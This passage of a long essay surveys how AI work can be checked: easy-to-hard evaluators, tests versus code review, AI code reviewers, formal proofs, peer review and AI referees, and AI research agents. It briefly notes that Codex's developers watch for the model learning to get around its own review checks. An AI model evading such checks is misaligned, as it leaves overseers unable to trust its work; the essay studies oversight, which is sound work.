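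The experiments offer little direct support for the transfer that Pfau expects. The methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found transferred from chat preferences to mathematics and code, which are easier to check. In the other direction, Burns and colleagues found that learning in small steps helped with chess, where answers are clear, but did not improve reward modeling. That is only one method on old models, and it concerns the transfer of a training technique, while Pfau was writing about a model's skills. Still, it is a reason not to assume that what works on puzzles will work on human judgments.

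The argument of Bowkis and colleagues holds, but it leaves room for partial validation. They suggest testing agents on research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results but the agents do not. Good performance on this test would be real evidence, though weaker for questions that research never settles, since finished projects with clear results are probably easier to judge than the rest. Hase and colleagues faced the same restriction because they could test only on questions with reliable labels.

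Bowkis and colleagues' other remedy, understanding generalization well enough to predict it, also seems some way off. Hase and colleagues disagree with Kordi and colleagues about how far training carries over between easy and hard exam questions, where every answer is known. Until researchers can explain that disagreement, a prediction about research judgment or strategy would need separate evidence.

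How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a suggested experiment wastes an afternoon, the researcher can try another, so usable generalization is good enough. Bowkis and colleagues focus on deciding whether an advanced AI is safe to deploy, where a mistake could do great harm before anyone corrects it.

### An evaluator trained on easy mathematics

The most relevant experiment for an overseer would train a judge on easy cases and test its judgment on hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Their models could learn from both problems and solutions at levels 1 to 3, but only from the problems at levels 4 and 5.

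The researchers trained a generator to write solutions and an evaluator to score them. The best version of the evaluator learned from easy problems to judge both the individual steps and the final answer. For each test problem, the generator wrote many solutions, and each one counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the evaluator's score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Then 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.5, even though more solutions give 12.

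Weighted voting did better than a simple majority, especially on the hard problems. The best system, with 34 billion parameters and 1,024 solutions per problem, answered 52.5% of the 500 test problems correctly. Models of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, reached at most 46.0% by simple majority over 256 solutions. Today's models solve these problems easily, but the comparison still shows that the evaluator improved the choice of answers, without an answer key, on problems harder than any it had learned to judge.

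The approach also worked on programming problems. When an evaluator trained on introductory exercises picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition-level problems it rose from 0% to 3%, or three problems out of 100.

Sun and colleagues then used the evaluator's scores as rewards for training a smaller generator. Its overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the best earlier result from training on all five levels. Most of the gain came on the easy problems. Converted from percentages, correct answers rose from 105 to 128 on the 238 easy problems and from 39 to 42 on the 262 hard ones. With a different set of training solutions, correct answers on the hard problems rose from 32 to 39. The evidence that the evaluator can help choose among solutions to hard problems is therefore much better than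 the evidence that it can teach a model to produce them.

This experiment is closer to oversight than the others because the trained model has to judge somebody else's work. In most of the others, the model answers questions and the experimenter checks its answers against a key. Sun and colleagues still needed a key to find out whether the evaluator had helped, and they compared only final answers, so a solution with a faulty argument counted as correct if it ended in the right number. They deliberately did not use the evaluator's accuracy on individual steps as their main measure. That makes sense if the aim is to answer more competition problems, but a reviewer of a research paper needs to know whether the argument supports the conclusion.

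The evaluator's task was also easier than that of an overseer who must accept or reject a single piece of work. Weighted voting can succeed even if the evaluator gives wrong solutions fairly high scores, as long as the correct answer has the highest total score. This method relies on many solutions ending in exactly the same number, and two good business plans will hardly ever match word for word. When the evaluator was used instead to pick the single highest-scoring solution, accuracy was lower, at about the level of a simple majority vote.

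The training also made some small use of answers to hard problems. Sun and colleagues set aside another 500 problems from all five levels and used accuracy on them to choose which version of each model to keep after reinforcement learning. Someone with answers only to the easy problems would have had to choose by accuracy on those, and might have kept a different version.

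## Code review: what tests catch and what reviewers must judge

The experiments with programming problems used tests to decide which programs were correct. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so a computer can score thousands of programs in minutes. In ordinary software work, a change that passes its tests still has to go through *code review*, in which another developer reads it and decides whether to accept it into the project.

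### One change and four questions

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes a small code change in its *Research Update* (2025). The task was to add a function to the JavaScript library stdlib that returns part of a text, counting characters the way a reader sees them. JavaScript's built-in `slice` counts storage units instead. An English letter takes one unit, a tulip emoji takes two and a family-of-four emoji takes eleven, so `slice` can split an emoji. The new function takes a text, a start position and an end position. Positions begin at 0 and the returned part stops just before the end position, so 0 to 3 of "hello" gives "hel".

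Someone reviewing this change has four questions to answer.

| Question | Is there a checker? |
|---|---|
| Does it pass the tests? | Yes. A computer runs them. |
| Does it do what was asked on inputs nobody tested? | Only for a no. One wrong output proves a bug. |
| Is it secure? | Only for a no. One working attack proves a hole. |
| Can other people maintain it? | No, apart from formatting rules. |

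### Why passing tests is not a certificate

The maintainers' version of the function came with 26 test cases. Suppose a developer submits this instead:

```
function sliceGraphemeClusters( str, start, end ) {
    return str.slice( start, end );
}
```

The function passes every test that uses English, Chinese or empty text, because each of those characters takes one storage unit. It fails the tests with emoji and Hindi. A project that tested only English and Chinese would have accepted it, although the request was for a function that does not behave like `slice`.

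A less obvious mistake, cutting flag emoji in two, would get past all 26 tests because none of them contains a flag. Each flag emoji consists of two special letters, such as F and R for France.

A test suite checks only a sample of a practically unlimited set of inputs, so passing it is not a certificate of correctness. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, then 26 randomly chosen tests will miss it about 97% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. Developers don't choose tests at random, and they can often do better by targeting likely problems, but they won't target problems they haven't thought of. Sampling is even less reassuring for security, since an attacker can search for an input that fails.

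Some flaws in code don't affect its output. An AI agent that METR tested on this task wrote a version with a special case for texts that contain zero characters. The special case never applies, because the code calculates the number of characters by adding one to the number of breaks it finds, so the result is always at least one. Empty texts still come out right, so comparing outputs can't reveal the mistake. A maintainer may waste time working out what those lines are for, and a reviewer must judge whether that is reason enough to send the patch back.

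### Patches that pass but would not be merged

METR tested an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from stdlib and the Python library Hypothesis. The agent couldn't see the tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged into its project's main code without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that a patch that passed would need another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the whole task.

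That was a small sample from two projects with strict standards, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. METR improved on this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by recruiting four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, each with hidden tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the main analysis, METR counted patches that failed the tests as ones the maintainers would reject.

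The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower from the maintainers than on the tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some patches over style and project conventions, and others because they found that the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

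The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which is as informative as the main result. Nobody would use a factorization checker that rejected a third of correct answers. The maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about small fixes. Dividing by 68% adjusts for good patches that reviewers reject, but not for bad ones they accept.

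The study was harder on the models than real work would be, because they had one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better. The study shows that a test score and a maintainer's decision measure different things.

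### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. In 2024 OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by paying software engineers to clean up the original SWE-bench, with three engineers independently reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found seriously flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

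In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests checked for details missing from the task description. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave this function another name failed immediately. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

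The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble solving, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. OpenAI was looking at failures, which overly strict tests cause. It could easily have missed tests that are too lenient, because the undeserved passes they cause would mostly be among the tasks it did not audit.

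A model that passes an unfair test may also be relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The patch worked, but the score partly reflected the model's memory.

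OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation after a similar audit. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. The two groups differed most over tests that check too few of the task's requirements and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

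Nobody had a checker for whether the tests were good, so experts had to read them in several rounds, and they still disagreed. OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the fact that developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular patch, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them as a general standard for solving the problem.

### Known bugs and CriticGPT

To measure how well reviewers find bugs, researchers need to know how many bugs the code contains. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better.

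OpenAI used planted bugs to study AI reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into code written by a language model and described them. CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code, then reviewed the code, as did other models and people. The contractors rated each review from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems or complained about bugs that did not exist. The models caught more bugs than human reviewers paid by OpenAI.

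The planted bug turned part of the evaluation into something close to verification. A rater who knows that line 40 should use "less than" can easily tell whether a reviewer reported the error. Planted bugs are therefore good for comparing reviewers, since they all face the same bugs. A reviewer who misses most of the planted bugs is probably not safe to rely on.

A high score is harder to interpret. People plant bugs they can think of, unlike most natural bugs, which their authors usually did not anticipate. When Leike presented an earlier experiment with planted flaws, he conceded that people tend to introduce flaws that are not very hard to find. An audience member added that a detector might pick up traces of the tampering instead of the flaw itself. For example, an altered line may stand out because its style differs from the rest of the file.

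Planting bugs also leaves the rest of the code unlabeled. If a review misses the planted bug but describes another one, somebody has to work out whether the second bug is real. In the 2024 study, contractors compared reviews of code with natural errors and preferred the model's review to a person's 63% of the time. Their preference is useful evidence about bugs that nobody planted, but the contractors may have missed bugs themselves.

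### An AI reviewer in daily use

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday work as part of its coding agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code. A model with this access catches more critical problems and raises fewer false alarms than one that sees only the changed lines. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change made at the company.

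Its designers had to choose between *recall*, the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports, and *precision*, the share of its reports that are correct. They favored precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 10 in time and trust. Reporting a suspicion with a 50% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average, while reporting one with a 10% chance loses 8. The break-even point is about 21%, so the tool should report only suspicions that are at least that likely to be right. That makes sense for a busy team, but a review without comments can conceal several weak suspicions. Trębacz and colleagues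 warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

They report that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. The figure is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written changes. This suggests that many comments are useful, but an author may also make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or dismiss a correct warning. The figure also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

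The researchers measured recall on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. This is some of the best evidence that reviewing can take less computation than writing in practical software work. But the test contains only bugs that somebody has already noticed. It cannot confirm a new bug that the reviewer finds, and measured recall does not fall if everyone has overlooked a certain kind of bug.

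Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so the reviewer could share the writer's blind spots. The reviewer's recall also fell faster on code written by Codex as the researchers reduced the computation available for review. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this, so they compare how often the reviewer finds something worth fixing in human and AI code. Similar rates are mildly reassuring, but they would also result if AI code had more bugs and the reviewer missed more of them.

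Companies have a strong reason to use such tools anyway. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% while the time available for review stayed flat. Meta's automatic system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them, with one-fiftieth the production incident rate of human-reviewed code. The system leaves riskier changes to people, so this comparison does not show that it reviews fifty times better. It does suggest that Meta can identify many changes that need little human attention, which is probably more useful than trying to read everything equally carefully.

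### Confirming a bug and ruling bugs out

The main argument for using AI reviewers is Leike's, that a bug is much easier to confirm than to find. The security reports that open-source projects now receive are good evidence for it. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 such reports about radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, sent by a free scanning service that runs Anthropic's model Mythos. Radare2 has over a million lines of code and a single maintainer. Each report included steps to reproduce the fault and a log from AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The maintainer could test every report and found no false alarms.

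Earlier in the year, the maintainer had fixed all the bugs that an OpenAI tool had found. By then the project had been through years of human and automated testing as well as an AI review, and although every known bug had been fixed, hundreds of unknown ones remained. Leike acknowledged this limit in his talk, saying of a code base checked with an AI assistant that "you might not find all the problems". The project may still contain bugs beyond those in the 372 reports.

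Even confirming a bug can take a lot of work. Leike agreed with a questioner that demonstrating a bug may take a complicated test case, which might contain a mistake. The overseer would then need help checking the test case. This hardly matters for a crash, because the program either crashes or it doesn't. Whether other behavior counts as a bug depends on what the program was supposed to do.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases in which software violates the implicit rules for how it should work. If a shop's software lets a customer use the same voucher twice, it has a logic bug, but nothing crashes and AddressSanitizer reports no error. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A model may well point out that a voucher works twice, and anyone can then confirm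 this, but someone who knows the business still has to decide whether the shop meant to allow it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

*Formal verification* is an attempt to supply the missing certificate. It starts with a *specification*, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and a small, well-tested program checks each step. The method is decades old but used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4, for instance, took 20 person-years.

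Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the project automatically turned these tests into specifications. A fuzz test can show that a program did not crash on the inputs tried, while the corresponding theorem states that the program will not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover all of those inputs, because their number has about 150 million digits.

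*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof checker Rocq checks them. A person needs to read only the specification and the assumptions, which is ideal for an overseer as long as those parts are short and clear.

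The work also revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A program with such a bug has no valid proof, so Claude had to fix the bug first. Google's machines were already testing these libraries automatically, which shows how much a very large sample of test inputs can miss.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs guarantee. The compiled programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, within these bounds:

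- The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the particular ways in which the fuzz tests call the libraries. A program that calls a library differently gets no guarantee.
- The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The proofs describe a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the guarantee may not hold.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers the compiled instructions, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it.

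A more important limit is that not crashing is only a small part of what people want from a library. A text-slicing function that always returned an empty string would fully satisfy a no-crash specification. Ruling out crashes and memory errors is still very valuable, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer. But it checks only part of whether the code is secure, and almost nothing about whether the code does what someone asked for.

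### Writing down what the code should do

Checking more than tests cover requires a fuller specification, which John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues is hard to write. He imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app and receiving a large chunk of C code. Formal verification could in principle show that the code does what he wants and has no security holes, but he argues that expressing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that he might not understand what he wants well enough to express it. He would also expect a good security expert to distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

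The slicing function shows what he means. Its specification might say that the result consists of the characters from the start position up to the end position, but it would also have to define a character. The rules for where one visible character ends and the next begins cover joined emoji, skin tones, accents and flags, and writing them out formally is a large part of programming the function. If the specification left out the rule that two letters can form one flag, the proof checker would accept a proof that the version that splits flags is correct.

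The objection is weak for some properties. "Does not crash" means the same thing for nearly every program, so the project with Theorem could reuse existing tests. Sometimes a published standard already sets out the rules. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard. Only a minority of programs have a precise public standard, but they include much of the software that other programs depend on, such as compression and encryption.

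AI can also write the specifications. ScienceToStartup summarizes an experiment by Sosso, Arora and Spitters in which Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, while the benchmark's own scoring accepted 81.3%. So writing specifications may soon take little effort. But somebody had to decide that the specifications that the scoring rejected were arguably valid, and the intended behavior was already known for the benchmark problems. For a new program, a person would have to compare the specification with what they intended. That still takes much less reading than checking the code and its proof, at least when the specification is short.

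Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models as proofs have become easier to produce. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had an AI translate software into the formal language Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 patches for bugs and timing errors. The patches are valuable even if the translation was unfaithful, because developers can confirm each bug in the real program. But a proof that no bugs remain would depend entirely on the translation. If the translation left out the possibility of two payments arriving at the same moment, for example, the proof would hold for the Lean model while the real program could still lose money.

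Better tools help less with Wentworth's condition that people must first understand what they want. A customer who orders an app often learns what it should do only after using an early version and disliking it. Even with a correct proof that the early version met its specification, the customer would still have asked for something else.

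## Scientific claims: what referees, replications and formal proofs can establish

Some scientific claims are equations that a computer can check in seconds, and others rest on experiments that take years to repeat. Checking is easiest in mathematics, where an unusually clear example appeared in July 2026.

### A counterexample in three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, another map can undo the original near that point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, states the conjecture as the claim that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then a single polynomial map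 undoes the whole map.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how casual the post was. Alpöge had used the model Claude Fable to find a map that sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
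- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Multiplying out the determinant takes a page or two of algebra, and everything cancels except −2. But the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points, so no inverse exists. A reader can check the second point by hand. At that point xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, v = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

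The map and the two points are a certificate in the same sense as a pair of prime factors. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code that runs the check. Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had also confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle, and others had done so with Lean. The map settles the question for three or more variables, because a map can leave any extra variables unchanged, but it does not settle the two-variable case.

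### What a proof checker leaves to people

Most theorems have no certificate this short, but a formal proof can be very long and still take little work to check. In September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

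Somebody still has to read the theorem, as with a software specification. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. The statement "a − b + b = a" is therefore false there, and someone who doesn't know the convention could misread a correct theorem that uses subtraction. The Jacobian counterexample is unlikely to be misread this way because its statement involves only polynomials. A theorem about fluids has to define a smooth flow, a solution and a breakdown, and a specialist should read those definitions.

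Deciding whether a theorem matters requires a different kind of judgment from checking its proof. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force, so OpenAI's theorem answers it. But many mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid could break down without such a force, which the September proof doesn't address. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can. Like the September proof, theirs has a computer-checkable version. A proof checker would accept both proofs, but it would also accept a correct proof of an unimportant theorem.

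### Referees and planted errors

The proof assistant Lean cannot check the findings of a drug trial, so journals send such papers to referees, who advise the editor. To test how much referees notice, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped them notice more.

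Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a similar test with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them after the first paper made little difference.

These figures partly understate what referees can do. A referee who finds a fatal flaw can reasonably recommend rejection and stop reading, since the editor doesn't need a complete list of errors. But this doesn't explain the errors missed by reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and they missed more than the others. Several referees help to the extent that they notice different errors. If each had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, three together would find about 66% of them. The gain is smaller if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

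### Two committees with the same papers

Planted errors test whether referees notice specific faults. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested referees' overall verdicts in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: about half the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

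The last two figures describe the same result. Suppose the committees each accept 25 of 100 papers and disagree about 25. Then each has accepted 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected, and they agree on only 12 or 13 acceptances. Committees that chose at random would agree on about six. So the referees do much better than chance, but each committee rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. The 77% agreement that Leike cites as evidence that evaluation is easy is consistent with this, because most of the agreement is about papers that both committees reject.

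The committees also do not fully check the papers they accept. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line, and reviewers do not have time to repeat the experiments.

### Repeating the experiment

A replication tests an empirical claim more directly by collecting new data. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 published psychology studies. Of the originals, 97 had reported a statistically significant effect, but only about 36% of the replications did. SCORE, a later project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, found that about half of the social-science papers it retested replicated.

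Laboratory work is more expensive to repeat. The Reproducibility Project in cancer biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. It finished 50 of them, from 23 papers, in eight years for about $2 million, or $40,000 per experiment. Many papers did not describe their methods fully enough for anyone to repeat the experiments without the authors' help, and some authors didn't provide it.

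A failed replication does not prove that the original study was wrong. A replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five, which makes any single failure hard to interpret. The new team may also have changed something that mattered, such as the age of the participants. Chance misses cannot explain the psychology results, however, because about 80 of the 100 replications would have succeeded if all the effects were real and of the reported size.

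A result can replicate and still be misinterpreted. Suppose ten surveys in ten countries find that people who eat more fish have healthier hearts. If wealthier people eat more fish and also get better medical care, all ten surveys would show this pattern even if fish does nothing for the heart.

### AI systems as referees

Referees are scarce and replications are slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can find errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. At those rates, someone using o3 on all the papers would have had to read about 315 reported problems to find 19 of the 91 errors.

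Scores have risen a great deal since then.

| Study | Errors to find | Share found by the best single system |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged errors in ten fields | 21% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 of those errors, in mathematics and computer science | 90% |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors in psychology papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning | 71% and 81% |
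| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | One known error per economics paper | 99% |

The studies used different papers and scoring methods, so the rows are not directly comparable. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested only errors in equations and proofs. Their grader was more lenient than SPOT's, and a person audited its decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors in a single reading. Google's tool found 26 using the same model, but it splits each paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones. Son and colleagues had chosen papers from 2024 onward so that the models of the time would not have seen them in training. A 2026 model may have seen the papers and their retraction notices, which would make the task easier.

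In one case Google's tool rejected a false claim about abstract spaces and produced a specific counterexample, which a mathematician can check without trusting the tool. Many of its other comments offered no such evidence. Before the 2026 deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, authors could run their own papers through it. Among those who answered a survey, 12% at STOC, which specializes in theory, and 35% at ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. But only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. The authors knew their own papers and could usually tell which comments to ignore, which would be harder for a referee or an editor.

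### Missing statements and false alarms

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in his first attempt because they were too obvious, so he made them subtler, often by deleting information. GPT-5.5 then found 71 of the 100 errors, and 11 system configurations together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader should ask whether they had tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

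GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, at a cost of about 30 cents a paper. About 440 of the comments matched no planted error, and Litvak did not measure how many of those were correct. At five minutes each, a person would need about 37 hours to assess them, or nearly four hours a paper.

False alarms can be less of a burden than this. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had AI systems review papers with four types of planted error, as well as clean copies, and report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. Detection was best for errors that a computer could help check. On the astrophysics papers, a coding agent that wrote and ran its own checks found 91% of the numerical errors but only 27% of the misrepresented citations. Their own system, SKEPTHICAL, which must retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the misrepresented citations.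 Calculation can't settle whether a cited paper supports a claim, because that is partly a matter of interpretation.

The 99% figure comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026). Their project used AI to write 1,000 papers on the effects of economic policies in under four months, far more than the researchers could afford to have people check. They report that automated checkers found only about 30% of the errors 18 months earlier, and that the price of finding half of them has fallen roughly 90-fold in a year. The checkers do worse when a paper contains several errors, and their stated confidence is too unreliable to show which papers need a human reader. An AI-written paper may well contain more than one error, so the 99% is probably too high for the papers the project wants to check.

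Planting errors also takes judgment. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had language models insert the errors, and a manual audit found that 82.5% of the sampled changes were valid errors. A reviewer could lose points for correctly ignoring the others. The researchers also warn that models may plant the kinds of mistakes that other models detect easily.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a test in which specialists with doctoral-level expertise checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had mixed in some claims whose answers they already knew, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly without help. These claims were hard to check, even though the researchers knew the answers, because checking one could mean reading several long documents.

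| Kind of check | Approximate cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the Jacobian counterexample | Seconds of computing | That the conjecture is false |
| Conference review | 12 hours per paper, by Leike's estimate | What a few experts think of the paper |
| AI review in Litvak's test | From less than a cent to $50 per paper, plus the time to assess the comments | A list of possible errors |
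| Replication in cancer biology | $40,000 per experiment | Whether the result appears again |

### AI agents with an open research question

The errors in these tests are specific mistakes in existing papers. A research project also depends on choices that are not exactly right or wrong, such as which idea to test and when to give up on it. Kirgis and colleagues studied these choices by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data.

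The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. They had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the conference's six-point scale. They gave one of the agents' papers a 2, "reject", and the other a 1, "strong reject".

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely on their own, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors. The authors found the agents' early ideas sensible and close to their own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when these failed, wrote a paper arguing that a whole class of methods would not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the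 original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

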